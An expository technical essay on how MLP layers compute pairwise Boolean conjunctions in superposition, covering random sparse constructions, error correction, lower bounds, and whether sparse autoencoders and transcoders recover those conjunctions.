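# Boolean conjunctions computed in superposition by MLP layers, and what dictionary learning recovers of them

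## What is a layer that computes conjunctions, and what would it mean to recover them?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks do this, describes those numbers in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "the text is in French" or "the previous word is New". One of the simplest things a layer can do with two features is compute their conjunction, a new feature that is present exactly when both are. A layer can compute far more conjunctions than it has neurons if each conjunction shares its neurons with many others. To interpret such a layer, researchers usually train a second, wider network on it, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, hoping that each unit of the second network will represent one feature. Whether any of those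 units represent the conjunctions depends on what the layer computes and on the second network's training objective.

### Features, sparsity and the layer

A feature here is 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent. Most of the definitions below come from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). Binary features are a simplification, and Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that real networks also use features with several values or continuous ones. A layer's input features are $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and an input is *s*-sparse if at most *s* of them are 1. Sparsity seems natural for text, since any one passage involves few of the possible subjects, names and languages, but Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question how many features of real networks are sparse.

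An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works in three steps. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, its bias. It then applies a nonlinear function, in this case ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Finally a linear readout takes weighted sums of the neurons. With *d* neurons this gives

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad z = Rh + c,$$

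where the vector *h* is the layer's activation, *W* and *b* hold the neurons' weights and biases, and *R* and *c* belong to the readout.

The conjunction (AND) of two features is 1 when both are 1. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
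| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column equals the AND column, so a single neuron with weights of 1 on two inputs and a bias of −1 computes their conjunction exactly. This is impossible without the ReLU. Any weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, *g*, satisfies $g(0,0) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0$, because every term cancels. The same combination gives 1 for the AND column and −2 for the XOR column. The absolute errors on the four rows must therefore sum to at least 1 for AND and 2 for XOR, so the largest error is at least 1/4 for AND and 1/2 for XOR. The formula $(x_1 + x_2)/2 - 1/4$ achieves this minimum for AND. The constant 1/2 achieves it for XOR, so no linear formula has a smaller worst-case error than one that ignores the inputs. Once a neuron has computed AND, XOR is a linear function of the inputs and that neuron's output, $x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{AND}$.

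This suggests that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs simply by giving each pair its own neuron. With *m* inputs there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 inputs take 4,950 neurons and 1,000 inputs take 499,500. The layer is easy to interpret because each neuron represents one conjunction, but most neurons are inactive when few inputs are active. If three of the 100 inputs are active, three neurons fire and the other 4,947 output zero.

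### Storing features and computing them

The idea that a network might avoid this waste goes back to work on how networks store features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of sparse features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. In one network, five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were dense, training kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, along directions that overlapped. This arrangement, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. It causes interference, because a readout for one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps. Interference is rare if few features are active at once,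 and a ReLU can remove many of the small errors that remain.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

But a network that reconstructs its input only stores features. To test whether superposition can also support computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, or 200 neurons for 100 features, but the network had only 40. Each neuron served one feature when inputs were dense, but when inputs were sparse enough, some neurons served several, and the network approximated the absolute value of more features than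 it had neurons. This is evidence from a trained model, but the task is modest because absolute value acts on one feature at a time, so there are only as many outputs as inputs. Conjunctions combine features, and the number of pairwise conjunctions grows with the square of the number of inputs.

A layer computes in superposition when it computes more new features than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) uses the term similarly, for implementing more nonlinear functions than there are dimensions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, instead reserves "computation in superposition" for layers whose inputs already overlap, and calls computing more features than there are neurons "compressed computation".

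Computing features also takes more neurons than storing them takes dimensions. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing *m′* features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Their bound applies to a network design that must be able to carry out any task in a family, depending on its parameters. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

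### The Universal-AND task

Hänni and colleagues chose one such fixed task, Universal-AND, as the test case for computation in superposition. The layer receives *m* yes-or-no inputs, at most *s* of them active. Using as few neurons as possible, it must produce an activation from which a linear readout can obtain the AND of every pair. In the easiest version, each input has its own coordinate. In a harder version, the inputs are themselves in superposition. They propose connecting each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that many neurons contribute to computing the AND of any one pair.

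Newgas trained networks on the easier version. The standard setting had 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons, about a fifth of the number the plain design would need. The readout is much larger, with one output for every ordered pair, but the task does not penalize its size. Newgas treats the readout as a proxy for whatever later parts of a network might need from the layer, such as a large share of the possible ANDs.

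Everything now hangs on what it means for a readout to "obtain" a feature. The definition that Hänni and colleagues adopt asks for a numerical value. A feature *f* is readable to within ε from the activation *h* if there are fixed weights *r* over the neurons such that

$$|\, r \cdot h(x) - f(x) \,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every allowed input } x,$$

where the readout may include a constant term. The vector *r* is the feature's readout direction. The same weights must work on every allowed input, including those on which other features interfere the most, so a low average error is not enough.

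Linear separability, a more familiar criterion, requires only that $r \cdot h(x)$ be larger on every input with $f = 1$ than on any input with $f = 0$. This would make Universal-AND trivial, because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ of the raw inputs is already 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise. Under the stricter criterion, the raw inputs are not enough, since no linear readout from them has a worst-case error below 1/4. A layer that makes the ANDs readable to within, say, 0.05 has therefore computed something that a linear readout from the raw inputs could not provide.

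The stricter criterion also lets computations build on one another. If two features are readable to within ε, with readout directions $r_1$ and $r_2$, then one more neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 \cdot h + r_2 \cdot h - 1)$, gives their AND to within 2ε, because the two errors add and a ReLU never magnifies an error. Linear separability doesn't guarantee this, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with the points (*u*, *v*) of a square, where one feature is "*u* is positive" and the other is "*v* is positive". Points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite weights cannot jump from near 0 to near 1 between them, so no such layer makes the AND readable to within any ε below 1/2. An MLP layer can still make this AND linearly separable, although Hänni and colleagues conclude that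 none can. The smaller of *u* and *v* is positive exactly when both are, and three neurons are enough to compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$. Their example still justifies the stricter definition, because it shows that a layer may be unable to compute accurately with features that are only linearly separable.

### Dictionaries: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

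In the Universal-AND task, we know the features in advance and can look for a readout direction for each, but in a language model we have to infer the features from activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption behind dictionary learning, which is that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. Dictionary learning aims to find that set.

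A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it describes. Its hidden units are its latents. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up one fixed direction per latent, its atom, in proportion:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e), \qquad \hat{h} = \beta + \sum_i c_i a_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the activity of latent *i*, $a_i$ is its atom, *E* and *e* are the encoder's weights and biases, and β is a constant vector (Cunningham and colleagues leave it out). Training adjusts the whole to minimise

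$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|.$$

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty on total activity, favors representing each activation with few latents, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The atoms have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues use the same weights for encoding and decoding. Bricken and colleagues train separate weights, and they applied the method to an MLP layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

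A transcoder, as defined in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), has an architecture and sparsity penalty similar to an SAE's, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore serves as a substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations that the computation produces.

Neither training objective includes a truth table, and the SAE's does not involve the layer's readout. Universal-AND requires a direction for measuring each conjunction, whereas an SAE is trained to find directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the activation. The definitions do not require these directions to be the same, so a proof that every conjunction is readable is not by itself a reason to expect an SAE to have an atom for any of them.

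### What a dictionary might return

In Newgas's setting of 100 inputs (three active at a time) and 1,000 neurons, a dictionary's latents might represent the 100 input features, each firing whenever its input is present. They might instead represent the 4,950 pairwise conjunctions, three of which would be active at a time. A very wide dictionary might even have one latent for each of the 161,700 possible sets of three active inputs, and would then need only one latent to fire at a time.

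These possibilities can coincide. If exactly two inputs are active on every example, the pattern and the conjunction are the same event, so an observer cannot determine from activations alone which one a latent represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that when two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An experiment on such a layer therefore has to vary the number of active inputs for its result to favour one reading over another.

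A dictionary might also learn latents that match the layer's individual neurons. In the plain design that would be ideal, since each neuron computes one conjunction, but in a layer with shared neurons the conjunctions would still be mixed together. Something similar happens in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 openly available transcoders and found that latents closely aligned with single neurons make up a substantial fraction of those active in late layers.

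The latents might also match nothing on this list. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the best solution of an idealised SAE in closed form and shows that it does not in general equal the true features. Features that share their dimensions with many others are too small in this solution, and some nearly vanish. The analysis concerns stored features, but it is relevant to conjunctions because they share their dimensions heavily in a layer with few neurons.

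Whether a dictionary recovers a layer's conjunctions matters because people use dictionaries to draw conclusions about networks. Bricken and colleagues say a good decomposition would let us monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour by changing a feature's value, and show that it used a given property of the data on a given example. Elhage and colleagues had a more ambitious use in mind, which was to enumerate all of a network's features and so begin to argue that certain harmful circuits do not exist in it. That argument requires the list to be complete. Suppose a layer receives "the user asks for a password" and "the user is a stranger", and later layers act on the conjunction of the two. A dictionary with latents for only the two inputs would describe them correctly but omit the conjunction the layer computed. Someone who searched the dictionary for that conjunction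 would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the network had no such feature.

A replacement for part of a network can predict its outputs accurately while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, and compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same result in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a Boolean model whose true circuit is known, where transcoders that span several layers can rewrite a computation of several successive steps as a sum of single steps. The outputs still match, but a reader who traced the circuit through the transcoder would miss the intermediate results.

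## How can a few neurons compute every pairwise AND?

The plain design needs a neuron for every pair because each neuron reads only two inputs. If each neuron reads many inputs, as Hänni and colleagues propose, any two inputs can share several neurons. Those shared neurons together compute the pair's AND, and each also helps compute many others.

### The random construction

Suppose that each of the *m* inputs has its own coordinate and that the layer has *d* neurons. For every input and every neuron, we draw a connection at random, with weight 1 with probability *p* and weight 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1. If *c* of the inputs that a neuron reads are active, it outputs

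$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - 1),$$

which is 0 for *c* = 0 or 1, 1 for *c* = 2, and 2 for *c* = 3. A neuron therefore detects that at least two of its inputs are active, but its output alone does not determine which two.

The readout supplies the missing information. Let $\Gamma(k,l)$ be the set of neurons that read both input *k* and input *l*. To obtain the AND of the two inputs, we average the activations of these neurons:

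$$z_{kl} = \frac{1}{|\Gamma(k,l)|} \sum_{i \in \Gamma(k,l)} h_i .$$

If *k* and *l* are the only active inputs, every neuron in the set has two active inputs and outputs 1, so the average is 1. If one of them is active and no other input is, every neuron in the set outputs 0. Errors arise only when other active inputs, which I'll call outsiders, reach some of the same neurons. Each outsider is expected to reach a fraction *p* of the set, so it typically adds about *p* to the average.

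The list of connections determines the readout weights, so no training is involved. Each input has one random set of neurons, which is reused by every pair that includes the input. Adler and Shavit call this arrangement input channels. The same idea works for conjunctions of *n* inputs if the bias is −(*n* − 1) and the connections are dense enough for any *n* inputs to share some neurons.

### A layer of 1,000 neurons

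With 100 inputs, at most three of them active, and 1,000 neurons with *p* = 0.1, an average neuron is connected to 10 inputs and an average input to 100 neurons. A given pair of inputs shares about 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 neurons, and a given triple shares about 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1. Each neuron contributes to about 50 of the 4,950 ANDs.

When inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are active, about 28 neurons fire because they read at least two of them, compared with three in the plain design. The value read out for a pair depends on how many of its two inputs are active.

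About ten neurons read both *a* and *b*. When both are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, except the one that also reads *c*, which outputs 2. The average is therefore about 1.1, slightly above the correct value of 1.

For *a* and an inactive input *x*, the correct value is 0. Of the ten neurons that read both, about one also reads *b* and another also reads *c*, and each of these outputs 1. The reading is therefore about 0.2, with *b* and *c* each contributing 0.1. There are 291 pairs of one active and one inactive input.

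In the remaining 4,656 pairs, both inputs are inactive. A neuron in the set for such a pair fires only if it also reads two of the three active inputs. This is rare, so the average reading is about 0.03.

All the errors are positive because the neurons never output less than zero. Subtracting 0.1 from every readout brings each of these averages to within 0.1 of the correct value, and the same holds when fewer than three inputs are active. This looks like a clear improvement on the error of 1/4 that a linear readout from the raw inputs can achieve.

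### The worst triple

These are averages over random connections, but the definition of readability requires a small error for every pair on every allowed input. With 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, some will be far from average.

The number of neurons that a triple shares follows a binomial distribution with mean 1. Over 161,700 triples, the largest value is probably about 8. Suppose *a*, *b* and *x* share eight neurons, and *a* and *b* are active. The pair (*a*, *x*) has about 17 neurons, eight of which *b* also reaches, so its reading is about 8/17, or 0.47, instead of 0.1.

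Pairs that share very few neurons are worse still. About two pairs are expected to share only one neuron, and in roughly one random draw out of five, at least one pair shares none, so the averaging readout is undefined for it. If a pair shares a single neuron, that neuron also reads about ten other inputs. When any one of those is active together with one member of the pair, the reading is 1, the same as for a true AND. Of the 485,100 combinations of a pair and a third input, the binomial distribution predicts that about 37 will give a false reading of 1. No threshold can fix these. A readout that also used neurons outside the shared set might do better, but Hänni and colleagues prove their guarantee for the averaging readout.

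### Why the theorem has logarithms in it

Making the shared sets larger fixes this, because their sizes then stay close to the average. If a pair shares *L* neurons on average, the probability that it shares fewer than half that number falls exponentially with *L*. Since there are about *m*²/2 pairs, *L* has to grow at least in proportion to log *m* for us to expect no bad pairs. We also have to control the overlaps of triples in a similar way.

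Hänni and colleagues set

$$p = \frac{\log^2 m}{\sqrt d},$$

so that a pair shares about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ neurons and a triple about $p^3 d = \log^6 m / \sqrt d$. An outsider then reaches a fraction $\log^2 m / \sqrt d$ of a pair's neurons, which becomes small as *d* grows. They check three cases, according to whether none, one or both of the inputs in the pair are active, and show that for a fixed *s* the readout is accurate in each.

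This argument bounds the probability of failure for one input at a time. To cover all inputs together, they use the fact that there are at most on the order of $m^s$ of them, while the probability of failure falls faster than any power of *m*. Some single draw of the connections must therefore work for every allowed input. The resulting theorem is that, for a fixed *s* and large enough *m*, there is a layer that makes every AND readable to within ε with

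$$d = O\!\left(\frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

neurons. The number of ANDs grows as *m*², so the saving over the plain design is enormous for large *m*. The eighth power is more than their own argument requires. The errors they derive case by case are at most of order $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$, which would give $\log^4 m/\varepsilon^2$, but they combine the cases into a looser bound.

The factor 1/ε², by contrast, is unavoidable. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a limit on reading *F* features linearly from *d* < *F* dimensions. If the readouts are scaled so that each feature reads as 1 when it is present alone, then some feature must add at least

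$$\sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}}$$

in absolute value to the reading of another. This is close to $1/\sqrt d$ when *F* is much larger than *d*. We can apply the result to the layer's activations on inputs with exactly two active features, treating the AND of each pair as one of the *F* features. A readout's constant term counts as one extra dimension. It follows that no layer of *d* neurons, however cleverly designed, can make all the ANDs readable to within much less than $1/\sqrt d$. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² neurons at least.

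### Inputs that are already in superposition

In the harder version of the task, the inputs themselves share dimensions, as the outputs of an earlier layer might. Hänni and colleagues give each input feature a unit vector $\phi_k$ in *d* dimensions, with all the vectors nearly orthogonal. The layer receives the sum of the active features' vectors. The dot product of this sum with $\phi_k$ is the value of feature *k*, plus an error of about $1/\sqrt d$ from each other active feature.

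The only change the construction then needs is for each neuron to add up the dot products corresponding to its random subset of inputs, instead of the inputs themselves. Since both steps are linear, a single *d* × *d* weight matrix performs them together, without computing the *m* separate values.

The cost is additional noise. Each neuron reads about *pm* of the recovered values, and almost all of those should be 0 but carry a small error. If the errors have random signs, their sum grows with the square root of their number. With *p* about $1/\sqrt d$ and a fixed number of active features, the total error in a neuron's input is about

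$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt d}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \frac{m^{1/2}}{d^{3/4}},$$

ignoring logarithms. This is small only if *m* is well below $d^{3/2}$, or equivalently if *d* is well above $m^{2/3}$. Past that point, neurons start to fire on noise.

Hänni and colleagues give this width, $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$, in their abstract, where the tilde means ignoring powers of log *m*. But their theorem for superposed inputs gives a width of $\tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$. For a million inputs, leaving out ε and the logarithms, the two widths are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

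The appendix suggests where the difference comes from. Its main theorem covers a chosen list of ANDs rather than all of them. Hänni and colleagues represent the list as a graph with a vertex for each input and an edge for each requested AND, and in the proof *m* is the number of edges. The argument closely follows the one for their error-correction layers, which works for *m* up to about $d^{3/2}$, so the width is about $m^{2/3}$, where *m* now counts ANDs. To obtain the all-pairs task, they keep only $m_{\text{in}} = \sqrt m$ inputs and request every pair among them, which makes about *m* ANDs. Substituting $m = m_{\text{in}}^2$ into the width gives $m_{\text{in}}^{4/3}$, which is more neurons than inputs, but the corollary states a width of $\sqrt{m_{\text{in}}}$.

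I therefore would not rely on this derivation for the √*m* width, but the width is probably right because it follows from a different result in the same paper. Hänni and colleagues show that with random dense weights instead of sparse ones, *d* neurons can handle any number of superposed inputs polynomial in *d*, including *m* = *d*². That result assumes that the same number of features is active on every input. If the number varies, their method needs two more layers to equalise the lengths of the input vectors. The all-pairs task alone therefore does not require the exponent 2/3, which comes from the sparse construction and the requirements for chaining layers together.

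### Error correction between layers

A network that computes ANDs of ANDs has to use one layer's results as the next layer's inputs. Each result has some error, and the next layer adds up many results, so the errors could grow exponentially with the number of layers. A network can prevent this with a nonlinear step that rounds each result to 0 or 1, since the correct value is always one of the two. A better linear readout would not be enough, because Borobia and colleagues' limit applies to every linear readout.

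Hänni and colleagues build a layer that does this. It first reads every feature linearly, errors included. It then writes each feature into a new random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, with a weight of +1 or −1 chosen at random for each. If there were no errors, every neuron would now hold a whole number. The layer restores whole numbers with a staircase function made of steps such as

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23),$$

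which is 0 for *x* below 1/3 and 1 for *x* above 2/3. Eight ReLUs make a staircase that rounds to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. Any error smaller than 1/3 disappears completely.

Suppose 20,000 features, three of them active, share 10,000 dimensions. Each feature is written into about 58 neurons, so each neuron receives about 115 features. The reading of a typical feature is off by about 0.017. With random signs, 115 such errors add up to about 0.19, which is below 1/3. If the sum is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds 1/3 in about 7% of neurons, and rounding recovers the exact value in the rest. The theorem avoids these exceptions by keeping *m* smaller than $d^{3/2}$ by a factor of a suitable power of log *d*.

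Two active features can still share a neuron, and the new readout for one then picks up part of the other. The error after correction is therefore about $\sqrt{s/d}$, up to logarithms. If the rounding worked, this error does not depend on the size of the earlier error, so errors no longer accumulate.

A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can compute a deep Boolean circuit. For a circuit with *m* gates in each of *L* layers, where *L* is at most polynomial in *m*, Hänni and colleagues state a width of $\tilde O(m^{2/3}s^2)$ and a depth of 2*L*. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate at most *s* features in every layer of the circuit. This is the least secure of their results because, as Shi and colleagues note, it rests on a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

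### Bounds for a family of tasks

In the Universal-AND task, the number of inputs determines the list of ANDs. Adler and Shavit's lower bound instead applies when one network design must handle any list of *m′* ANDs, in any order. The order matters because the next layer must read each result from the right place.

The bound comes from a counting argument. A network could output the ANDs of *m′* fixed pairs of inputs in *m′*! orders, and each order is a different function. If Alice picks one order and sends Bob only the parameters of a network that computes it, Bob can recover the order by activating both inputs of one pair at a time and seeing which output responds. The parameters must therefore contain enough bits to distinguish *m′*! possibilities, about $m' \log m'$. The bound has the same form if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of Bob's tests.

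Turning bits into neurons takes two further assumptions. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, and the network consists of a fixed number of *n* × *n* matrices, then *n*² has to be at least on the order of $m' \log m'$, so

$$n = \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{m' \log m'}\right),$$

where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. With 1,000 inputs and all 499,500 pairs, for example, specifying an order takes about 8.7 million bits. This would fill a single matrix of eight-bit weights about 1,045 neurons wide.

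Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this bound, with $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons in a constant number of layers. It computes any such list exactly when at most two inputs are active, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. How the network computes an AND depends on how many of the requested ANDs its inputs belong to. If both inputs belong to few others (at most $m'^{1/4}$), the network connects them to a random set of neurons chosen for that AND, called an output channel. If both inputs belong to many ANDs, a separate set for each AND would cause too much interference, so the network uses input channels, as in the all-pairs construction. A third method handles ANDs that combine the two kinds of input. In all three cases, the network then averages over the relevant neurons, encodes the results for the next layer, and rounds off the remaining noise. Because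 the outputs are exact, any number of these networks can run in sequence. Allowing $v$ active inputs instead of two multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order $v 2^v \log m$.

For deep computations this improves on the exponent of 2/3. But the lower bound seems to rule out the smaller widths for the all-pairs task. With every pair included, *m′* is about *m*²/2 and the bound becomes about $m\sqrt{\log m}$ neurons. Hänni and colleagues need only a power of log *m*, or √*m* with superposed inputs.

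There is no contradiction, because the all-pairs task leaves only the order of the pairs to choose. Under Adler and Shavit's bound for unordered lists, with no errors allowed, the parameters need enough bits to specify which *m′* of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 possible pairs the network should compute. Specifying half of them takes about one bit per possible pair, but specifying all of them takes no bits because there is only one choice.

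In the all-pairs construction, the bits that specify the order of the ANDs are in the readout, which has one row of weights for every pair. Changing the order rearranges these rows but leaves the neurons and their input weights the same. With 1,000 inputs the readout has 499,500 rows, more than enough to hold the 8.7 million bits that the order takes. The bound on parameters therefore holds here too, but it doesn't imply the bound on neurons, because the readout is not an *n* × *n* matrix and Hänni and colleagues do not count its size as part of the layer's width. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of the all-pairs algorithm "outperforms our lower bound", and point out that it keeps inputs and outputs out of superposition.

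Shi and colleagues explain that exactness cannot fully account for the difference in width between the exact and approximate constructions, because applying a threshold at 1/2 makes any readout with an error below 1/2 exact.

| Result | Task | Neurons | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain design | Every AND of *m* inputs | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | Exact |
| Hänni and colleagues | Every AND, one coordinate per input | O(log⁸ *m* / ε²) | Within ε on all *s*-sparse inputs |
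| Hänni and colleagues | Every AND, inputs in superposition | Õ(*m*^(2/3)) in the abstract, Õ(√*m* / ε²) in the theorem | Within ε on all *s*-sparse inputs |
| Hänni and colleagues | Deep circuit, *m* gates per layer | Õ(*m*^(2/3) *s*²) | Within ε on all but a negligible fraction of inputs |
| Adler and Shavit | Any ordered list of *m′* ANDs | O(√*m′* log *m′*) | Exact with at most two active inputs |
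| Adler and Shavit | The same family, lower bound | Ω(√(*m′* log *m′*)) | Fixed depth and fixed bits per parameter |

### How large must a layer be?

None of these formulas is a practical estimate. Logarithms grow slowly, but their eighth power is large at any realistic size. For a million inputs, log₂ *m* is about 20, and Shi and colleagues calculate that its eighth power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. The formula also divides by ε², so for an error of 0.1 it gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the 5 × 10¹¹ that the plain design would need. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem does not specify the constant in front or even the base of the logarithm. The recipe for *p* is also impractical. For the layer with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it gives 1.4 with logarithms to base 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

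Most of this excess comes from the proof rather than from the construction. To see this, we can ask directly how many neurons make every pair safe. Let *t* be the largest fraction of a pair's neurons that we allow any one outsider to reach. If *t* is larger than *p*, a standard (Chernoff) bound on random sums shows that a given pair and outsider exceed this fraction with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-d\,p^2\,(1 - e^{-D})\right), \qquad D = t \ln\frac{t}{p} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}.$$

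There are about *m*³/2 combinations of a pair and an outsider. If the value for each is at most *t* and no more than three inputs are active, a pair's readout is at most 2*t* when its AND is false and between 1 and 1 + *t* when it is true. Subtracting *t* from every readout brings each within *t* of the correct value.

For a million inputs, an error of 0.1 and *p* = 0.043, this calculation gives about 800,000 neurons, and a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 80%. This is fewer neurons than inputs, and about 600,000 times fewer than in the plain design. The number of neurons grows only as log *m*, but it grows as 1/ε³ as the error shrinks, which is faster than in the theorem.

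With 100 inputs, the same calculation gives about 250,000 neurons, 50 times as many as the plain design. With 1,000 inputs it gives about 380,000, compared with 499,500 in the plain design. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but a more careful readout could reduce them. The calculation suggests that random sparse connections with this readout start to need fewer neurons than the plain design at around a thousand inputs, if every AND must be accurate to within 0.1 on every input. A network trained to reduce its average error has to meet a weaker requirement, and the networks that Newgas trained on this task learned dense circuits instead of sparse ones.

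*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives much more precise answers for a related problem. A *d*-dimensional vector stores *m* features, each with a random direction, and every pair has its own threshold unit to decide whether both features are active. The paper studies how large *d* has to be when *k* features are active. If *k* grows without limit but log *k* is small compared with log *m*, the required *d* is *k* log *m* times a constant that the paper determines exactly. With each unit's threshold halfway between its values for one and two active features, the constant is 16 if the expected number of wrong outputs has to go to zero, and 8 if it only has to be likely that all outputs are right. Optimising the threshold lowers these constants to 4 and 2 respectively.

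The two standards differ because all the units read the same stored vector. In a rare bad draw, one unusually large error affects many pairs at once, which raises the average number of errors without making bad draws more common. For ten active features among a million, the leading terms of Li and colleagues' formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, a width that real networks have. But this is only the size of the stored vector, and their design still uses one unit for each of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs.

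## Why are XORs and unused ANDs readable as well?

A layer that makes ANDs readable usually makes other functions of the same inputs readable too, including functions that no later part of the network needs. Part of the reason is that XOR, as noted earlier, is a linear function of two features and their AND:

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b),$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR and ∧ for AND. If readouts give *a*, *b* and their AND to within ε, this combination gives their XOR to within 4ε. In the other direction, the AND is half of *a* + *b* − (*a* ⊕ *b*), so readouts of *a*, *b* and their XOR give the AND to within 1.5ε. Where the inputs are readable, reading the AND and reading the XOR are therefore the same problem up to a constant factor.

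The same goes for the other Boolean functions of two inputs. Each of the 16 has the form $c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3 (a \wedge b)$. The coefficient $c_3$ is zero in six of them (the two constants, the two inputs and their negations). The other ten all contain the AND, so a layer that makes one of them readable along with the inputs makes all ten readable.

There is also a geometric way to see this. Let $\mu_{11}$ be the layer's average activation when both features are present, $\mu_{10}$ when only *a* is, and so on, and define the interaction

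$$\delta = \mu_{11} - \mu_{10} - \mu_{01} + \mu_{00}.$$

If each feature adds a fixed vector regardless of the other, δ is zero and the four averages form a parallelogram, so no linear readout can compute the XOR. If δ has any component outside the parallelogram's plane, a readout along that component responds to the AND but to neither input alone. A small δ has to be magnified, along with any noise in the same direction, so the readout's accuracy depends on how large the interaction is compared with the noise.

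The identity helps only if the inputs are readable from the same activations, and in the sparse random construction they are not. Every neuron in that layer outputs 0 when *a* is the only active input, just as when no input is active. Any readout therefore gives the same value in both cases, but *a* ⊕ *b* is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the readout's error is at least 1/2 in one of them. A readout that also receives the layer's input avoids this problem. Later layers of a transformer receive both, because a transformer adds each MLP layer's output to its input.

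The exception also disappears if exactly *s* inputs are active every time, with *s* at least 2. An active input then appears in *s* − 1 true ANDs and an inactive one in none, so summing the ANDs that include an input and dividing by *s* − 1 gives that input's value.

### XORs in language models

Hänni and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could explain a puzzle that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, reported in January 2024. The puzzle grew out of a dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding, without labels, a direction in a language model's activations that represents truth. In experiments at Google DeepMind, CCS had sometimes found the XOR of an answer and an irrelevant word in the prompt. Rohin Shah, who worked on those experiments, argued that the model represented this XOR linearly. CCS first normalizes the activations, which removes the answer's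 direction but leaves the XOR. Shah guessed that XORs would also appear in other settings, though not for every pair of features.

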